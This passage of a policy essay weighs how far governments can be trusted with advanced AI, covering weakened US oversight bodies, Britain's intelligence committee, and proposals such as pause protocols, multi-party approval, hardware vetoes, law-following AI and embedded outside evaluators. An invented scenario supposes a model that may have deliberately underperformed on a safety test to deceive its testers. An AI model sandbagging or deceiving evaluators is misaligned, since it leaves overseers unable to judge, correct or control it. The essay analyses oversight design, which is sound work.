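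An independent watchdog can still be wrong or biased, and secrecy would make its mistakes hard to notice too. Congress used to deal with this by reserving seats for both parties, as at the FTC and the privacy board. When the president can remove all of one party's members, the rest may have no one from the other party to point out what they missed.

### Checks that still work

Congress showed in June 2026 that it could still use a law's expiry date as leverage. Trump had made Bill Pulte acting director of national intelligence. As a housing regulator, Pulte had referred four of the president's political opponents to the Justice Department for alleged mortgage fraud. Some members of Congress refused to extend Section 702, a surveillance law, partly because of him. Hours later Trump nominated Jay Clayton instead, according to *As Spying Renewal Stalls in Congress, Trump Pulls Plug on Pulte*,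 from the progressive outlet Common Dreams. The timing suggests that the pressure worked, though those members also wanted privacy reforms and didn't get them.

GAO's audit of the weapons testers is another example. GAO belongs to Congress, so the defence secretary couldn't reorganise it when it examined his decision.

Officials have also begun investigating the AI incidents of 2026. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation of OpenAI that September over the attack on Hugging Face. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the FTC inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

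An FTC that answers to the president can still be a serious check on companies, but it would be a poor check on a national project, since he could dismiss any commissioner who embarrassed the project. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so he helps shape the administration's AI policy while his agency investigates the industry.

The president can't fire state officials. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to register with the state. Legislators in Illinois (SB 315) and California (SB 813 and AB 1405) have turned to outside auditors, and AB 1405 deals with registering them. Such measures could produce information about frontier developers even if the federal government stopped asking for it. They would lose much of their value if AI moved from companies to a national project, because a constitutional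 doctrine dating to 1819 generally prevents states from regulating the federal government's own operations.

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats more power to oversee the executive branch than to pass laws. They won both chambers, but with majorities too small to override a veto. From January 2027 they will choose the committee chairs, who can call hearings and demand documents, and their Senate majority can refuse to confirm the president's nominees. They can also attach conditions to funding for an AI project.

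A determined administration can delay complying with such demands for a long time. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. He did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office. Divided government also gives legislators a partisan reason to look for scandals, which can produce bad hearings as well as good ones. But a majority from the president's own party has the opposite incentive, and the president's party had controlled both chambers since January 2025.

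### Britain's intelligence committee

The United Kingdom has a different weakness. The prime minister nominates the nine members of its Intelligence and Security Committee, who come from both houses of Parliament, but Parliament appoints them and they elect their own chair. In July 2020 Prime Minister Boris Johnson wanted Chris Grayling to chair the committee, but its members chose Julian Lewis. Johnson expelled Lewis from the Conservative group in Parliament but couldn't remove him as chair.

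The committee struggles to get access because ministers can withhold sensitive information from it. The prime minister can also cut material from its reports. In 2018 the committee ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees early because the government wouldn't let it question the intelligence officers involved. In 2023 it complained that no prime minister had met it since 2014. In 2025 it objected that the Cabinet Office controlled its staff and budget, even though the committee oversees parts of that office.

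An American inspector general has broad legal access to an agency's records but little protection from dismissal, so she might see a failed test in a secret AI project and lose her job before she could report it. A British committee examining the same project has the reverse problem, because its members might keep their seats but never see the result.

### What a good record depends on

Aschenbrenner wants to rely on American institutions regardless of who holds office, because they have lasted for centuries. That record shows how officials behaved under the checks of the time, so it supports trust in their successors only while those checks, or equally good ones, remain in place.

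Suppose, as an invented example, that officials attempt a serious abuse of power in 10% of years and overseers stop nine attempts out of ten. Abuses then succeed in 1% of years, and the risk of at least one success over a decade is about 10%. If weaker overseers stopped only half the attempts, abuses would succeed in 5% of years and the risk over a decade would be about 40%, even if officials behaved no worse than before. The government's past record would not reflect this increase in risk.

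Aschenbrenner could reply that most of the oversight bodies that have changed are fairly new. Congress created inspectors general across the government in 1978 and the weapons testing office in 1983, after the country had lasted almost 200 years without them. The oldest checks are elections, courts, Congress's control of money and the states' separate powers, and all were still operating at the end of 2026. Judge Rita Lin ruled against the Pentagon over Anthropic that August, and voters changed control of Congress in November.

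But this reply supports a narrower claim than he needs. The older checks prevented a national coup but failed for decades to stop abuses by the FBI and CIA, which is why Congress added specialised overseers in the 1970s. More inspectors and committees were watching the agencies during their later record, including the abuses that came to light. Anyone who would trust an intelligence agency with advanced AI because it has behaved better since then is relying partly on people like the inspectors general whom Trump fired.

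## Arrangements that require less trust

Governments that distrust each other can still keep an agreement if each can check what the other does. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested whether seismic instruments could verify compliance with a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests. Both sides had to trust the instruments and the people who read them, but not each other's promises.

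Several writers want to apply the same idea to advanced AI. Checks like these move trust from one group to another, which helps if the second group is more competent, has better aims or is easier to hold to account.

### Safety rules inside a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes in her report that the US government has already taken over AGI development. Her three priorities for the project are to keep measuring how hard it is to control systems smarter than people, to keep open the option of giving up the race, and to plan from the start for what happens after AGI arrives. She also proposes seven safety features, listed below. The right-hand column adds the part of trustworthiness that each would mainly support.

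| Feature | How it would work | Supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information escalation | Technical staff must report dangerous capabilities to several bodies | Accountability |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can briefly halt a training run | Purpose |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts approve or refuse each major step | Competence and purpose |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the project's safety practices, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Accountability |
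| Geopolitics division | Analysts who don't build the AI track rivals and plan for crises | Purpose |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with treaties | Accountability between states |
| Automated research plan | The Board limits how much authority AI researchers get and how far they speed up the work | Competence |

The first feature matters most, because the others depend on someone hearing the bad news. Staff would report every quarter, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a predetermined list. Each report would go to the Board, named officials in the executive branch, the auditors and the risk monitors, so no single manager could suppress it. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that has carried urgent intelligence warnings to the president since 1959.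 In its first year, it cut the delay in delivering warnings from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

An engineer who disagreed with her superiors could take the dispute to a panel outside her chain of command, as staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. Someone else could represent her to keep her anonymous. She could also stop a training run through a single duty officer, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. She would have to give the auditors a written justification within an hour, and more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a saboteur could abuse this power. A milder version would only let staff request a pause, but that might be too slow in an emergency.

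The Board is the weak point. Hastings-Woodhouse models its membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five seats go to Senate-confirmed experts, at most three from one party. That body can only make recommendations, but hers could forbid the project to train or deploy a model. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss members of such a powerful board at will, so citizens would still have to trust the president not to interfere with it.

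*America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. The Harrises worry more about the people in command, and warn that one political appointee could end up with more power than any leader in history. They want overseers to talk to researchers "directly and constantly", because dozens of people told them that some companies use their policy teams to filter what officials learn. Researchers would have a duty to report problems. If a model became very persuasive, nobody would be allowed to use it alone. The project would halt if there was a serious security breach, if evidence suggested that the AI would be too hard to control, or if the oversight was close to failing.

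Many details are still missing. The Harrises ask how many people should have to approve a major decision and which decisions count as major, but don't answer. Most of the energy and security specialists they consulted, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. The Harrises therefore suggest that the Department of Energy supervise it while companies do the technical work. This would help the project run competently, though the department would again depend on the companies it supervised.

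Outside reviewers with security clearances could help with competence too, if they read the safety case and questioned the engineers. Kokotajlo's plan to publish safety cases would let far more people review them, but using only cleared reviewers would protect more secrets. The executive branch would also choose its own critics, because it grants clearances and can revoke them.

### Several keys and an expiry date

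Requiring several people to approve a dangerous step guards mainly against people with bad aims, since a would-be dictator would need accomplices. It can also catch honest mistakes. Suppose three officials separately judge whether a model is safe to launch, and each approves 20% of dangerous models and refuses 10% of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous model launched | Safe model blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
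| One official decides | 20% | 10% |
| Two of the three must approve | 10% | 3% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27% |

Requiring two approvals gives better results in both columns than relying on one official. Requiring all three almost eliminates dangerous launches but blocks more than a quarter of the safe ones. These figures assume that the officials make mistakes independently, and three officials who relied on the same misleading briefing might do little better than one.

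Engineers could build a veto over training runs into the hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes chips that would begin a training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. The parties would not have to trust officials to respect a veto, but they would have to trust whoever designed the chips and checked that no one had altered them. Belfield expected such features to need years of research.

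An expiry date also supports accountability, because it forces the government to ask again for its powers. Forethought includes expiry clauses in its ideas for a government-led project. Section 702 has a badly drafted one, which lets surveillance continue for nine months after the law's expiry. A clause for an AI project would have to specify when the models stop running, as well as when officials lose the power to start new work. Congress would also need to be willing to let the project lapse, which is hard once an army depends on it.

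### Giving courts and legislators their own view

Forethought proposed in 2026 that the government log everything its AI systems do and treat the logs as federal records, which officials can't lawfully destroy as they please. Software would scan the logs and send anything suspicious straight to a court or a congressional committee. If a tax agency told its AI to look for errors only in the returns of opposition donors, for example, legislators could find out without waiting for a leak.

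Someone still has to decide what counts as suspicious. If government AI took a million actions a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, a committee would receive 100 false alarms daily. Officials could also find a method that the logs didn't cover, as FBI staff did when they used the filter that let them read messages without recording a search.

Forethought therefore wants legislators and judges to have AI tools, training and technical staff of their own. It proposes reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. These measures would help overseers do their work competently, while the logs would help them hold agencies accountable. Citizens would still have to trust that committees meeting in secret will act on what they read.

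It also recommends letting national security employees take concerns to Congress. The law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger", which an engineer with an ambiguous test result might be unable to prove. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

Some of Forethought's proposed rules might pass, because Congress has to approve defence and intelligence bills every year and members can attach rules to them. Forethought accepts that its rules could slow the government's adoption of AI, and says that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition.

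### AI that refuses illegal orders

The most direct replacement for soldiers and clerks who can refuse orders would be AI that refuses them too. In 2025 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI", which would serve its users loyally but decline to break the law for them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that they took the idea from the law on human agents. An employee who commits a crime on her boss's orders is still responsible for it, so the boss can't escape the law by delegating the crime.

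An AI system can't give every law equal weight, since there are thousands and some conflict. O'Keefe and colleagues start with settings where the stakes are highest, such as government, and with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An AI agent in a ministry would refuse to help jail a journalist without charge, but it might not have to settle a dispute about procurement rules. Forethought regards it as unsettled which laws to choose and how an agent should judge whether an act is probably illegal. At a minimum, it suggests prohibiting government AI from helping to undermine the constitutional order.

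Even an AI system that obeyed the law perfectly could cause harm where the law has gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts, such as buying location records, are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at enormous speed or scale. Many laws also depend on what the accused intended, a test that is hard to apply to a machine.

The greater difficulty is that someone must write the rule and someone must check that the model follows it. In a crisis like President Yoon's martial law decree, the system would have to act on somebody's reading of the law, possibly the president's own, long before a court ruled. Testers would probably also need the model's weights and training data to make sure that nobody had trained in a secret exception. Law-following AI would support purpose by limiting what officials can do with it, but only if both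 the rule's author and the tester are independent.

### Sharing control beyond one state

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving development to one or more companies whose shares people and governments worldwide could buy. The host government would regulate the companies and could stop a dangerous product, but it would promise not to seize them, so each side could refuse the other. Bostrom thinks long-tested property law would protect this balance better than an institution invented for the purpose. Investors in China would also have less reason to sabotage a company they partly owned.

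He argues that this is fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. A project that belonged equally to all Americans and only to them would score about 0.96. He estimates that global share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and owning a share doesn't guarantee control over its vote, because fund managers cast many of the votes. By his figures, three of them control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies.

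Bostrom's boldest idea is to let foreign governments jointly shut down the data centres. Each of *M* countries would regularly send a signal, and the machines would run only while at least *N* signals arrived. To stop them, *M* − *N* + 1 countries would have to stay silent. With nine countries and *N* set at four, any six could shut the project down. This would give other countries real power over an American company that broke its promises. But the Pentagon seems very unlikely to rely on computers that six foreign governments could switch off.

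Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and the leading companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter, which several allies helped to pay for. He compares it with a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities, and ranks it first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he notes that the F-35 became notorious for delays and rising costs. The partnership would mainly support accountability, since an American president would have to persuade other elected governments. It would offer little protection if those governments shared the president's fear of falling behind, and citizens of countries outside the alliance would have to trust all the member governments.

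William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have argued for an international project modelled on Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a satellite network under temporary rules and later renegotiated them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the most dramatic reason for such an arrangement. If AGI rapidly designed better AI, the first project to build it might gain an overwhelming military and economic lead over the rest of the world. The board that decided whom the AI obeyed would then be a world government, even if nobody had intended to create one.

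On that assumption the note favours a coalition of democracies, because if one member became authoritarian the others could oppose it. Votes would be weighted so that small countries didn't get a hundred times as much influence per person as the United States. The weights would be fixed so that a country couldn't gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after some years, when people could design a better one with AI's help.

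Forethought holds these conclusions weakly and doesn't claim that such a project would be best overall. The expiry date is especially doubtful. If the board had become a world government, nobody would be strong enough to make it renegotiate, so everyone would have to trust it to give up power voluntarily.

### Evaluators inside the companies

One arrangement that requires less trust is to let independent evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would do this, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Such evaluators make oversight more competent, because they can see how a company trains a model, and more accountable if they can tell the public what they find.

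Negotiations over that second condition were difficult. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports.

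Later that month, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They had no access to customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Newer partners get less access, and the biosecurity group SecureBio still needs approval to publish.

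On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised.

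The companies also choose who examines them. Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, although a group of evaluators had published a letter opposing such commercial ties. At OpenAI, two of three employees dismissed in October said they thought they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An employee who can't tell which account is right may decide talking to an evaluator is too risky.

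For now, an evaluator who found something alarming could warn the company and, within limits, the public, but couldn't stop anything. If the government took over the companies, these agreements might not continue after the move to classified sites.

### A warning two weeks before deployment

An invented case shows how much the arrangements differ. A secret American project plans to connect a new model to military networks in two weeks. Its safety team notices that the model may have deliberately done badly on a test. Suppose that 5% of such models deceive their testers, and that this warning sign appears in 60% of the deceptive ones and 10% of the honest ones. The chance that this model is deceptive is then:

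(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%

The model is probably honest, but there is nearly one chance in four that it isn't.

In a classified project under the executive branch, the team tells its manager, who may tell the project's head. The head can postpone the deployment, and so can the defence secretary or the president if they hear about it. None of them is required to act, and a head who promised the model by a certain date can reasonably say it is probably fine. An engineer who objects can go to the inspector general, but her complaint could take three weeks to reach Congress, a week too late. The agency could also dismiss it as a difference of opinion.

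Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, staff would have to report possible deception, so the Board, the named officials, the auditors and the risk monitors would all know quickly. The model couldn't get its new access until a supermajority of the Board accepted the safety case, which would shift the burden of proof from the people who are worried to the people who want to proceed. If the Board had five members and the rule required four votes, two doubters could block the access.

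In the allied version, five governments might each have staff on the project, and four would have to sign before the model got new access. All five would see the report, and any two could block the access by refusing to sign.

| | Classified executive project | Safety-features design | Allied project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who would learn of the warning in time | The team's managers, and whomever they choose to tell | The Board, named officials, auditors and risk monitors | Officials and experts from five governments |
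| Who could stop the deployment | The project's head, the defence secretary or the president | The president, or two of the five Board members | Any two of the five governments |
| What happens if nobody decides | The model goes ahead | The model waits | The model waits |

The safer designs have drawbacks. Three times out of four, the delay would hold back an honest model, perhaps while a rival caught up. Hastings-Woodhouse says that nobody yet knows how to write a sound safety case for AI much more advanced than today's, so following her rules would delay AGI until someone did. Telling more people also makes leaks more likely. If each person who knew had a 0.1% chance of leaking the warning, the risk of a leak would be about 3% with 30 people and 26% with 300. An allied government might also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a trade dispute.

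### Checks that can be taken away

Many of these checks would last only as long as the people they restrain tolerate them. A company can end an evaluator's contract, and a president can withdraw an executive order or revoke a reviewer's clearance. In the example, the president could probably dismiss the two doubters on the Board. The wording of the statute might then decide whether the Board could still stop him. The remaining three members could approve the deployment unanimously if the law required four-fifths of the members in office, but not if it required four votes regardless of vacancies.

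Checks are harder for a president to remove when someone else holds them. He can't dismiss a congressional committee or an allied prime minister, and he can't forge a foreign government's cryptographic key. He could still order soldiers into a data centre on American soil and have engineers replace the locked chips. That would take time and many people's help, and other governments would notice when their keys stopped working.

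A president has little reason to accept such limits once he controls the technology. They would be easier to agree on before anyone knows who will be in office when it arrives. Forethought expects a government project to begin in a crisis, when officials will adopt whatever plan already exists. So it wants someone to write a plan now that carefully divides power.
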